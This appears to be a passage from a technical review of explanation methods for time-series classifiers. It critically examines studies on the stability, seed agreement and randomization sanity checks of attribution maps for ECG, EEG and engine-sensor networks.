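On the power-demand data, two Integrated Gradients maps of the LSTM ranked about 93% of pairs in the same order. The figures were 53% for the TCN and 51% for the transformer, hardly better than chance.

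The LSTM's high agreement does not show that its maps are good. Balestra and colleagues report that the maps gave high scores only to the last time steps. If scores simply rise toward the end of every frame, the points in the series keep the same ranking wherever the series sits. When the power-demand series started at the top of the frame, the points that feature permutation scored highest included only 4% of the series. Random scores would have included 15%, if the test marked as many points as the series contains.

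Low agreement can also look worse than it is. On the wine data, feature ablation for the transformer found 95% of the series when it was at the top of the frame, yet $\tau$ was −0.11. The map located the series almost perfectly, and only the order of the points within it was inconsistent. If those points had similar scores, small fluctuations would be enough to reshuffle them, and a user who looked only at the highlighted region might not notice. (The shares that Balestra and colleagues report for the middle and bottom positions are identical in every row, which looks like a copying error.)

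### Was the map or the network inconsistent?

Balestra and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the explanation methods. That would follow if the networks processed the series in the same way at every position, but standard networks don't have to. An LSTM may forget early inputs, and a transformer usually receives the position of each time step. Training on all three positions encourages the networks to make the same prediction at each, but they can still compute it differently from one position to another.

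Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, avoid this ambiguity by using networks whose output provably stays the same under a given transformation. One of their examples is an ECG shifted in time, with the samples that leave at one end re-entering at the other. If such a shift never affects the network's output, a faithful attribution map must shift by the same amount. With $S_g$ for a shift by $g$ steps and $G$ possible shifts, they measure

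$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{g} \text{sim}\big( \phi(S_g x),\ S_g\, \phi(x) \big)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that the map always moves with the signal. Any lower value must be the explainer's fault.

The gradient always scores 1 on this test. If $f(S_g x) = f(x)$ for every series, changing a value slightly before the shift has the same effect as changing it afterwards, so the two gradients are the same up to the shift. Integrated Gradients also passes if its baseline is constant over time, because the path from the baseline to the series shifts too. It can fail with a baseline such as a resting ECG, which has peaks at fixed positions. Crabbé and van der Schaar also show an image example in which Gradient SHAP's map changed after a transformation that left the network's probability unchanged.

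If Balestra and colleagues used a constant baseline and approximated the integral accurately, Integrated Gradients can't have produced the disagreement shown for it in the table on its own. The TCN and the transformer must then have responded to the position of the series or to the noise around it. The maps may therefore have faithfully described networks that treated the three frames differently. The cause is harder to identify for the other two methods, particularly feature permutation, which can introduce randomness of its own.

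A clearer design would move the noise along with the series, so that the three frames differ only by a shift, and would include a network built to ignore position. For ordinary networks, the experimenter could remove the same stretch of the series at each position and measure how much the score drops. If the drops match but the maps don't, the inconsistency probably comes from the maps, whereas different drops would mean that the network itself is inconsistent.

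Balestra and colleagues also swapped the column that held the series with a column of noise and found that the scores often didn't move with the series. For Integrated Gradients on the power-demand data, $\tau$ was 0.807 for the LSTM, 0.221 for the TCN and 0.123 for the transformer. But they trained separate networks on the swapped and unswapped data, so the network was not fixed. The two networks would have been equivalent if they had started from the same weights, with the weights for the two columns swapped to match, and had otherwise trained identically. The low agreement may therefore reflect differences between training runs, so this is closer to a test of agreement between seeds than of stability.

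*CoLaX* (2026) shows how the choice of measure can make a good map look unstable. It presents a new explainer and tests it with added noise, changes in amplitude and shifts of 1, 2, 3 and 5 time steps, keeping only altered series with the same predicted class. Rank correlations between the maps averaged 0.96 to 0.99. The overlap between the highest-scored points was only 0.72 for shifts, but a perfect map should move with the pattern, which reduces the overlap. A perfect map that marked 16 consecutive time steps would also average 0.72 over those four shifts. Shifting the second map back before comparing would remove this effect.

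### A benchmark for many explainers

XTSC-Bench measures stability on 120 artificial datasets built the same way as those of Ismail and colleagues. Half have one channel and half have 50. Höllig and colleagues trained a convolutional network and an LSTM on each dataset, kept the networks with accuracy above 90%, and compared eleven explainers. Nine produce attribution maps, and the other two are example-based, meaning they return an altered series that the network assigns to a different class.

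On single-channel data, methods that alter the input and observe the output were less sensitive to small changes than the example-based methods. Neither type of network consistently gave more stable explanations than the other. Höllig and colleagues found no clearly best explainer and saw room for improvement everywhere, especially on series with many channels.

The comparison with example-based methods may not be fair. Höllig and colleagues derive scores from an altered series by dividing each change by the original value, so a small change to a value near zero can produce a very large score. One of the two methods uses an evolutionary search, which may find a different example each time it runs. Some of that method's apparent sensitivity to the input could therefore come from randomness in the search.

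The benchmark also assumes that the network's output stays about the same after a small change to the input, but a faithful map may still change. Höllig and colleagues themselves give an example of why stability shouldn't decide the choice of explainer. One map was identical before and after the change but marked the wrong part of the series, so they preferred a less stable map that marked the right part.

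### Randomness and settings in the explainer

LIME's random masks can produce different maps for the same series. Fixing the random seed would make the map repeatable, but no more accurate. The instability tends to grow with length, since a series with $n$ segments has $2^n$ possible masks and LIME samples only a small fraction of them. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), a study of event sequences from business processes and similar systems, found a correlation of about −0.66 between sequence length and LIME's stability across runs for a neural network, but only −0.16 for a model based on decision trees.

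*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of a ranking to trust. The method runs the explainer 50 times, estimates the distribution of each input's score, and counts how far down the ranking the distributions remain clearly separate. On tabular data, SHAP's ranking was usually reliable at least as far down as LIME's. The paper also shows that the reliable part shrinks when more inputs share the same range of scores. This is a problem for time series, where neighboring time steps are often nearly interchangeable.

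Using fewer segments reduces the randomness but makes the map coarser. Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, treat how to divide a time series into meaningful parts as an open problem, and their method looks for natural boundaries. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InteDisUX*, point out that *LIMESegment* always used three segments in their experiments, which allows only eight different masks, so most of its 100 samples were duplicates. With so few masks, the software could evaluate all eight and eliminate the sampling error. The boundaries would still affect the result, however. If one runs through the main spike of a heartbeat, the map divides the spike's importance between two segments.

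Tran and colleagues describe another failure, on a dataset of pedestrian counts. The classifier assigned all of LIME's altered series to the same class, and LIME gave every segment a score of zero.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the series:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CRITS*, note that the user must choose both the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies, and that two runs can differ even with the same settings. Adding copies reduces the random error, while changing the noise level changes what the method measures.

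If a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, SmoothGrad's expected score for each input is the probability that it is the larger one after noise is added. For inputs of 1 and 0.9, the expected scores are 0.92 and 0.08 with $\sigma = 0.05$, but 0.56 and 0.44 with $\sigma = 0.5$. At the higher noise level, averaging over 50 noisy copies leaves a standard error of about 0.07 in each score. More copies would reduce this error, but not the difference between the two settings.

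The same example suggests why SmoothGrad often does well on stability tests. Raising the second value from 0.9 to 1.01 flips the plain gradient, but with $\sigma = 0.5$ SmoothGrad moves only from (0.56, 0.44) to (0.49, 0.51). It is more stable because it averages the slope over a wide neighborhood, which also makes it a less accurate measure of the slope at this particular series.

### Two repairs for LIME

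Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2024), in *SEGAL time series classification*, trace much of LIME's instability to out-of-distribution inputs. The network's output may vary erratically among the altered series LIME generates, so each random sample leads to a different linear fit.

SEGAL makes three changes. It trains a transformer to fill in the masked values with plausible ones. It also keeps between half and all of the series on average, whereas standard LIME keeps about half. Finally, it weights the altered series by their rank instead of their distance from the original. If $k$ is the rank and $N$ the number of altered series, the weight is

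$$w_k = \exp(-\alpha k / N)$$

so the closest series always count most, whatever the units of the data. The software searches for the value of $\alpha$ that makes the explanations most stable.

Meng and colleagues explained each test series 20 times and measured the overlap between the top 1% of inputs from different runs, where 1 means that the runs always agreed. They used 14 time series datasets and one of handwritten digits. OptiLIME, an earlier method, keeps LIME's usual masks but also tunes the weighting for stability. These are some of the results for transformers:

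| Dataset | LIME | OptiLIME | SEGAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterTrajectories | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| RacketSports | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

SEGAL clearly improves on LIME, but LIME ran with its default settings, while SEGAL and OptiLIME could be optimized for the same measure that the test used. The comparison with OptiLIME is fairer, and SEGAL's average gain over it is only 0.06. The test is also easier for short series because the top 1% contains fewer inputs, about two of 180 for RacketSports compared with 13 for ArticularyWordRecognition.

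Meng and colleagues acknowledge that stability is not enough. As evidence that SEGAL's maps are also faithful, they show that the maps mark the strokes of handwritten digits rather than the background, but this mostly shows that the maps are plausible. Realistic replacements may also create a problem. If the transformer can reconstruct a missing value almost exactly from its neighbors, masking that value barely changes the input, so the value will get a low score even if the network relies on it.

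InteDisUX uses no random masks. It cuts the series into short segments of equal length and scores each by adding up its Integrated Gradients. It then repeatedly merges two neighboring segments, choosing the pair whose merge makes the remaining neighbors most distinct from each other. A merge must not reduce this distinctness or the faithfulness score. The faithfulness score is how much reversing the highest-scored segment in time lowers the network's confidence in the correct class.

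Tran and colleagues tested InteDisUX on 12 datasets with five types of network. It beat LIMESegment on faithfulness every time, but this is weak evidence because InteDisUX uses the same faithfulness score to choose its segments. InteDisUX was more robust to noise on 8 of the 12 datasets. Its average robustness was 0.76, against 0.74 for LIMESegment and less than 0.3 for two earlier adaptations of LIME, so LIMESegment had already achieved most of the improvement over those simpler methods.

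Removing the random masks wasn't enough to make the maps robust to noise. When Tran and colleagues kept LIMESegment's segments and replaced only its scores with Integrated Gradients, robustness improved on 5 of the 12 datasets. Replacing those segments with merged ones then improved it on 11. Starting with more, shorter segments usually made the explanations less robust, although it increased their faithfulness scores.

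## Experiments that retrain the network or randomize its weights

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested twelve attribution methods on 90 ECG classifiers, and their results for SmoothGrad seem to conflict. Its maps were the most consistent between retrained networks, and replacing the points it marked as important harmed the predictions most. But its maps still partly resembled the originals after all the learned weights were randomized, so part of what they show may not depend on what the network learned.

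Randomizing a network's weights erases everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Retraining with a new seed gives a second network that has learned the same task from the same data. If a map is supposed to reveal something about the data, such as which part of the heartbeat a disease affects, it should look similar for both networks.

### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

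Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the randomization test for image classifiers. They computed a saliency map for a trained network, replaced the weights of its output layer with random values and computed the map again. They then randomized the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights were left.

Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU unit during the backward pass, stayed almost the same throughout. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. A developer can't use such maps to find a fault in a network, because an untrained network would produce much the same map.

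For Integrated Gradients and input × gradient, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers. But when they ignored the signs of the scores, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers.

This is because input × gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, multiply gradients by the input. Suppose a tenth of the values in a heartbeat have height 1 and the rest have height 0.1, and the gradients are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Two input × gradient maps with unrelated gradients then have a correlation of about 0, but taking absolute values first raises it to about 0.54, because both maps tend to be larger where the height is 1.

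The plain gradient can also follow the input without any training. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one small filter over an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. For a time series and a filter with weights $w_{-1}, w_0, w_1$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} w_k\, a_{t-k}$$

where $a_s$ is 1 if the unit at position $s$ is on and 0 if it is off. Where all the units in a stretch are on, the gradient is the same at every time step, and where they are all off it is zero. It takes other values only near places where units switch on or off, and those places depend on the shape of the curve. A random filter can therefore produce a map with landmarks at the waves of a heartbeat. On photographs, the same effect makes some attribution maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all.

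In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign and still showed the shape of the handwritten digit, so an analyst could easily have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

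Passing the randomization test proves little, although failing it is a warning sign. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that a map of random noise gets an almost perfect score, because it never resembles the map from before the weights were randomized. The test therefore favors noisy methods and can't rank methods fairly. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports that its maps lost much of their structure when the weights were randomized, but random noise would also have passed the test.

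A faithful map may also have good reason to keep some of its structure while the randomization is incomplete. Write the network as

$$f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$$

where $\varphi$ is the lower layers, which still have their learned weights, and $g$ is the randomized part. If $\varphi$ doesn't respond to an input, neither does $f$, whatever the weights in $g$, so a faithful map should give that input a score of zero both times. Binder and colleagues found an even simpler reason in a ResNet, a network with skip connections that copy a layer's input past the layer. After they randomized a single layer, its class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. The network itself had changed only in part.

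Binder and colleagues found that, on photographs, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomization test but clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on a test that blurred parts of the image. SmoothGrad's results on ECGs conflict in a similar way.

The results also depend on the input. If a picture shows one object on an empty background, almost any map will mark the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests because its maps marked the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network.

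### Ninety networks for nine diagnoses

Arends and colleagues used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. Their networks did not receive the full ten-second recordings. The ECG software had aligned the beats in each recording and combined them into one median beat with less noise, and the networks received eight leads of this beat. For each of nine diagnoses, Arends and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. (AUROC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random ECG with the diagnosis than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.)

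They tested the methods on 1,351 ECGs from 250 other patients. One map per method, network and test ECG makes about 1.46 million maps, and the additional experiments brought the total to more than 1.5 million.

The first experiment compared different methods on the same network and ECG. Correlations ranged from near zero to 0.96. The highest was between two closely related methods, Gradient SHAP and a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the input. DeepLiftSHAP agreed less well with the other baseline methods, with correlations as low as 0.34, and methods from different families agreed little. Arends and colleagues rightly treat these correlations as a measure of how similar the methods are rather than how faithful they are, since the methods measure different things. Differences in sign may also explain some of the low correlations, because a map of absolute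 gradients can't correlate well with a map whose scores are both positive and negative.

For seed agreement, they correlated the maps that one method gave for networks with different seeds. The average ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, and most methods were between 0.41 and 0.65. Grad-CAM was the most erratic, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The diagnosis made little difference: averaged over all methods, agreement was between 0.54 and 0.62 for every class. (The paper also gives an overall average of 0.52, which is hard to square with nine class averages of at least 0.54.)

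The randomization test covered only one network, which detected atrial fibrillation. As its layers were randomized from the output toward the input, the correlation with the original maps fell for every method within the first three steps, at about the same rate as the network's AUROC. For most methods, the correlation ended near zero. It fell more slowly for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, and some correlation remained even when all the weights were random.

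In the last experiment, a deletion test, Arends and colleagues replaced the highest-scored 1% of points, measured the AUROC and repeated this until they had replaced 30%. They interpolated the new values from neighboring points and added a little noise.

| Method | AUROC after replacing 30% of the points |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Plain gradient, input × gradient, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
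| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

None of the twelve methods was a random ranking, so it is unclear whether Grad-CAM did any better than chance.

Grad-CAM may be too coarse for this task. The network halves the length of the series every two layers, and nine halvings are enough to reduce a one-second beat from 500 time steps to one. If Arends and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, as is usual, its maps would have had no separate scores for the leads and may have had only a few distinct values along the beat. If so, the poor result is good evidence against using Grad-CAM with this network, but weak evidence against using it on longer recordings.

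### Why SmoothGrad's results conflict

Arends and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation do not fully depend on the learned weights. This is true, but every map also depends on the ECG and the network's architecture. A map can therefore reflect what the network learned and also contain patterns that would appear without training.

A simple model shows how the two experiments fit together. Suppose a share $c$ of a map's variance comes from the ECG and the architecture, a share $l$ comes from features that every trained network learns, and the rest is peculiar to one network. If the three parts are independent, and a random network's map contains the first part in the same proportion, then

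$$\text{seed agreement} = c + l, \qquad \text{correlation after full randomization} = c$$

A copy of the ECG would score 1 on both measures, and pure noise would score 0 on both. Neither measure is very useful alone, but their difference estimates $l$, the part that matters to an analyst who wants to learn about the data. For example, if SmoothGrad's correlation after randomization were 0.3, subtracting it from the seed agreement of 0.82 would give an estimate of about 0.52 for shared learning. The real calculation would need random networks for all nine diagnoses, not just one.

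SmoothGrad might have a large $c$ because of how it averages gradients. Captum, the software package that Arends and colleagues used, returns absolute values for the plain gradient by default. If they kept this setting and built SmoothGrad on top of it, each SmoothGrad map is an average of absolute values. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the points were ten times as large as the rest, two unrelated maps of absolute values had a correlation of 0.54. The same arithmetic applies to any gradient that has random signs but tends to be larger at certain time steps. If each map averages 50 independent draws, the correlation rises to 0.98, because averaging reduces the random variation but keeps the shared pattern. Gradients from noisy copies of one ECG are far from independent, so the actual effect must be smaller, but it would still raise both SmoothGrad's agreement across seeds and its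 correlation after randomization.

Guided backpropagation needs a different explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which suggests that the method partly reconstructs the input, even in a network with random weights.

The median beats may add to the problem, because a single heartbeat on a nearly flat line resembles a picture of one object on an empty background, and the software had already aligned the beats. Arends and colleagues' data would allow a control similar to the pictures with several objects. All the networks received the same ECGs and only the diagnosis varied, so one could compare, for example, the maps of an atrial fibrillation network and a bundle branch block network for the same beat. If SmoothGrad's maps agreed almost as well between diagnoses as between seeds, they would reveal little about either disease.

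Skip connections are unlikely to explain the result fully. Arends and colleagues used a ResNet, so skip connections could slow the decline during the first few steps, but they can't carry learned information once all the weights are random.

SmoothGrad's success on the deletion test is partly independent of all this, but the test favors the method. Neighboring samples are two milliseconds apart and usually almost equal, so interpolating an isolated point barely changes it. Early in the test, much of the change may therefore come from the added noise. SmoothGrad averages the network's slope over noisy copies of the ECG, which is close to measuring how the network reacts to noise. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values measure the effect of a change from the baseline, which this test does not make. SmoothGrad may therefore be the best of the twelve methods at locating where noise does harm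 without being the best at identifying the features the network uses.

SmoothGrad's maps probably do contain information about the network, because the fall in AUROC to 0.50 would still be hard to explain if they depended on the ECG alone. But SmoothGrad could also produce convincing maps for a network that had learned nothing, and a cardiologist who saw only the map could not tell.

### Does low seed agreement make a map unreliable?

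Arends and colleagues count low agreement between seeds against the methods. They cite Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance, which requires functionally equivalent networks to get the same attributions. But networks are functionally equivalent only if they give the same output for every possible input. Having a similar AUROC is a much weaker condition, because two networks can both have an AUROC of 0.95 and disagree about many individual patients.

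The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients satisfy the axiom because they depend only on the function that the network computes. If either method gives different maps for two networks, the networks must compute different functions, provided that the Integrated Gradients maps are accurate and use the same baseline. For a method that samples at random, such as Shapley value sampling, part of the difference could be estimation error.

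Suppose one network recognizes right bundle branch block from lead V1, and another recognizes it equally well from V6. Each network's map faithfully marks a different 5% of the inputs, so the two maps have a correlation of about −0.05. A hospital that uses the first network learns from its map that a loose electrode at V1 would be dangerous. Either map would mislead a researcher who wants to know which leads the condition affects. Caraker and colleagues' impossibility theorem is about this situation.

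Arends and colleagues suspect that different starting weights lead to different but equally valid internal representations, and they doubt that the maps can support the discovery of new disease features. Their results by diagnosis fit this explanation, although the differences are small. Agreement was lowest for low QRS voltage and left ventricular hypertrophy, two diagnoses that doctors judge largely by the height of the main spike, which several leads record at once. Agreement was highest for first-degree AV block, where the main sign is one long interval between the P wave and the spike.

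The median beats may also have led the networks to use different evidence. Doctors recognize atrial fibrillation largely by its irregular rhythm, which a single combined beat can't show, so the networks had to use other signs, such as a missing P wave. Full recordings might increase agreement between seeds because they include the most obvious evidence, or reduce it because each network could rely on any of ten beats.

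A deletion test across networks could help find the cause of low seed agreement. The test would delete the points marked by network A's map and measure the damage to both A and B. If the damage to A is much greater, the two networks probably rely on different evidence. If deleting the points marked by B's map damages A as much as deleting those marked by A's own map, the differences between the maps have little to do with the networks, and low seed agreement is evidence against the explainer. Arends and colleagues already had the networks and maps needed for this test.

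For questions about the disease, averaging over networks is more promising than looking for one stable map. If maps from different seeds have a pairwise correlation of $r$, the averages over two separate groups of $k$ networks have a correlation of

$$\frac{k r}{1 + (k-1)\, r}$$

provided all the maps vary by about the same amount. With ten networks in each group, even Guided Grad-CAM's 0.29 becomes 0.80, and a typical 0.5 becomes 0.91. The average describes none of the networks individually. It also keeps whatever the ECG and the architecture contribute to every map, so it needs a comparison with an average over random networks.

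Attributions may also be more stable when compared by region rather than by individual pixel or sample. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) presents a method that divides images into regions and correlates the regions' attribution scores between models. These correlations stayed stable when the models were retrained with new seeds, although attribution maps can vary between seeds. The equivalent for an ECG would be to total the scores for each wave in each lead and compare the totals. Two networks that mark neighboring samples of the same P wave would then count as agreeing.

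High agreement between maps does not prove that two networks use the same properties of the signal either. Arends and colleagues note that a highlighted T wave could point to its height, its shape or the length of the QT interval, which ends with the T wave. *Playing the network backward* (2026) provides related evidence from image classifiers by comparing both the finished maps and the routes that attribution takes through the neurons. Randomizing the weights made the routes diverge from the first randomized layer onward, but some maps kept their structure. Across images, map similarity was almost unrelated to route similarity, with an absolute rank correlation of at most 0.19.

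The diagnoses in this study came from the ECG machine's own algorithm unless a physician had corrected them. Even if the maps agreed perfectly across seeds, features that all ten networks shared might therefore partly reflect that algorithm's rules rather than the disease. Arends and colleagues also used a single architecture, and Ismail and colleagues' artificial benchmark suggests that the choice of network can affect maps more than the choice of method. The ranking of the twelve methods may therefore not hold for a transformer or an LSTM.

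### Earlier comparisons on ECGs

Earlier studies disagreed on the best method. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) found Grad-CAM the best of eleven methods, whereas it did worst on Arends and colleagues' deletion test. Suh, Kim and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on single-lead recordings of about eight seconds to detect premature beats, which start in either the upper or the lower chambers of the heart. The dataset labels every beat, so they could check whether the attribution maps marked the abnormal ones.

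The first measure is the intersection over union between the points in the abnormal beats and an equal number of the highest-scored points. The second is whether the single highest-scored point falls in an abnormal beat. The third is a version of the degradation score described earlier. The results are averages over five training runs with different data splits and starting weights.

| Method | Overlap with abnormal beats | Highest point in an abnormal beat | Degradation score |
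|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 |
| Input × gradient | 0.218 | 0.574 | 0.875 |
| Plain gradient | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.116 | 0.398 | 0.237 |
| Random scores | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 |

Grad-CAM has a large lead on the overlap measure, which favors blurry maps. Suppose an abnormal beat has 200 points and the network uses only the 60 in its main spike. A faithful map ranks those 60 highest, and if the next 140 points in its ranking fall in other beats, the overlap is 60/340, or about 0.18. A map that blurs the spike over the whole beat could score close to 1. On the degradation score, Grad-CAM was practically tied with Integrated Gradients and three other methods.

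The plain gradient's results are almost the reverse of those in Arends and colleagues' study, where it beat Integrated Gradients on the deletion test. The size of the alteration may explain this. Suh and colleagues replaced windows of 16 points (64 milliseconds) with their average, a large change that can erase the detail of a wave, whereas the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes. Grad-CAM's task was also easier, because it only had to pick out one beat among several rather than part of a single beat.

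(The plain gradient and guided backpropagation have identical scores to four decimal places on all three measures. The most likely explanation is that the software computed the plain gradient both times, so the study probably says nothing about guided backpropagation.)

*Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) used a set of sanity checks to identify sensible attribution methods, and found quantitative evidence across a whole dataset that agrees with expert rules. This agreement makes the attribution maps plausible, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if there is independent reason to think the network follows the same rules.

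*Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* (Storås, Mæland and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods on a network that predicts ECG intervals and amplitudes. Medical experts judged the heatmaps, and a separate test measured how altering the ECGs changed the predictions. Some methods were clearly inferior, but none was consistently best, and the best method depended on which quantity the network predicted. The experts' judgments often differed from the test results, as one would expect if the experts were judging plausibility and the test was closer to measuring faithfulness.

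Storås and colleagues recommend applying several methods to find the most suitable one for each task. This is sensible if the analyst chooses between them using a test with a known answer. But if the analyst keeps the map that looks most medically convincing, trying more methods makes it easier to find a convincing map for a network that relies on the wrong evidence.

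## Reports from applications and studies with users

Papers that apply a classifier to a practical problem often include an attribution map as an illustration, and some now also test the map. In three such studies from 2026, on heartbeats, brain recordings and aircraft engines, deleting the parts of the input that the maps marked substantially changed the network's output. The benefit to users is less clear. Clinicians have rated ECG maps as only slightly helpful, and in two experiments many participants could not reliably predict a classifier's output from the explanations they saw.

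### Three applications that tested their own maps

*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* describes a convolutional network that sorts single heartbeats into five classes. The recordings came from 47 patients, and the reported test set contains 10,945 beats. The study used Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients to explain the network's predictions. Deleting the 20% of points with the highest attribution scores lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random points. Restoring only the top 30% recovered 91.3% of the confidence. Randomizing the network's weights reduced the correlation with the original attribution maps to 0.18. It is unclear which of the two methods these results describe and how many beats the tests covered.

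Random deletion is easy to beat on these data because every window is centered on the heartbeat's main spike, the QRS complex. A fifth of the 187 time steps is 37, or about 0.1 seconds, roughly the length of the spike. A fixed map that marked the middle of every window would therefore delete the spike from every beat without using any information about the network. The randomization result rules out a completely fixed map, whose correlation would have stayed at 1. But the spike's position could still account for much of the 42.6%, and comparing the result with that of the fixed map would measure how much.

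The network also received four numbers that describe the time between beats. The paper divides the attribution into 61.4% for the QRS complex, 19.7% for the P wave, 14.2% for the T wave and 4.7% for the rest of the signal. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the four numbers. Yet one of the five classes consists mostly of beats that come too early, so the time since the previous beat is obvious evidence for it. The T wave's share is doubtful too, because the window ends 0.26 seconds after the peak of the QRS complex, while the T wave usually ends 0.3 to 0.4 seconds after it, according to the paper's own figures.

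When the researchers added noise, the QRS complex's share fell only from 61.4% to 58.9%, but an average share can stay stable while individual maps change. The data description is also inconsistent. It puts 22 of the 48 recordings in the test set, which would make about 50,000 beats rather than 10,945, so it is hard to tell whether the training data included the test patients.

Ramaiah, Nomani and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Self‐Supervised Temporal Transformer for Participant‐Level Classification of Depressive Symptoms*, used EEGs from 102 people, 29 of whom had elevated symptoms. They ranked the channels with Gradient SHAP and used the transformer's attention to see which moments mattered. Across networks trained on different subsets of the participants, the channel rankings correlated at 0.69 on average and the attention patterns at 0.74. For 96 people with a second recording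 about an hour later, the channel maps from the two recordings correlated at 0.63. The network's probabilities for the two recordings correlated at 0.71, so some of the change in the maps may reflect a change in the network's response.

The attention patterns probably agree because the networks favored certain positions in the window, whatever the signal contained there. The participants were resting, and the software cut their recordings into two-second windows starting one second apart, so nothing in their brain activity should be tied to the start of a window. Yet attention was strongest between 0.3 and 0.75 seconds and between 1.15 and 1.65 seconds after the start.

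Removing the five highest-ranked channels lowered the predicted probability of elevated symptoms by 0.18, compared with 0.06 for five random channels. This test covered only the people with elevated symptoms whom the network had classified correctly (21 in the main results), and left out the 16 it had wrongly assigned to that group. The top five channels lie next to each other along the middle of the head, and neighboring electrodes record much of the same activity. Removing five adjacent channels leaves fewer close substitutes than removing five scattered ones, so random groups of adjacent channels would be a fairer comparison.

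*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict how many operating cycles a simulated turbofan engine has left. Because these networks predict a number rather than a class, the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers. The study used Integrated Gradients and occlusion to explain an LSTM, and attention weights to explain a transformer, on 40 test engines.

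| Method | Change after deleting the top 20% | Remaining error after restoring only the top 20% | Correlation after slight noise | Correlation between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 cycles | 11.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 12.6 cycles | 39.1 cycles | 0.98 | not tested |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that engineers should prefer Integrated Gradients or occlusion to attention. They may be right, but their comparison changes the network as well as the explanation method. Attention also gives every sensor the same score at a given time, so its top 20% consists of six complete cycles out of 30, while the other methods can choose individual sensor readings. The study doesn't include random deletion as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 36-cycle change is due to the choice of readings.

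Nguyen and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing a deletion curve and the agreement between seeds with every heatmap, because all three methods looked almost perfectly stable when only a little noise was added.

### Clinicians' ratings of ECG maps

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (2024), Riek, Gokhale and colleagues asked three clinicians to read 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain and judge whether a blocked artery was causing a heart attack. The clinicians then saw saliency maps from a convolutional network trained on the same task and answered questions on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, they rated the maps 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness. Their confidence in the network's predictions was higher, at 1.71.

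The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasized leads I and aVL even when other leads showed obvious changes. Riek and colleagues attribute this mismatch partly to the network's filters, which combine the twelve leads. Those leads might also have been informative, since a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart often causes an opposite change in aVL. The ratings can't show whether the maps were misleading or the network used different evidence from the clinicians.

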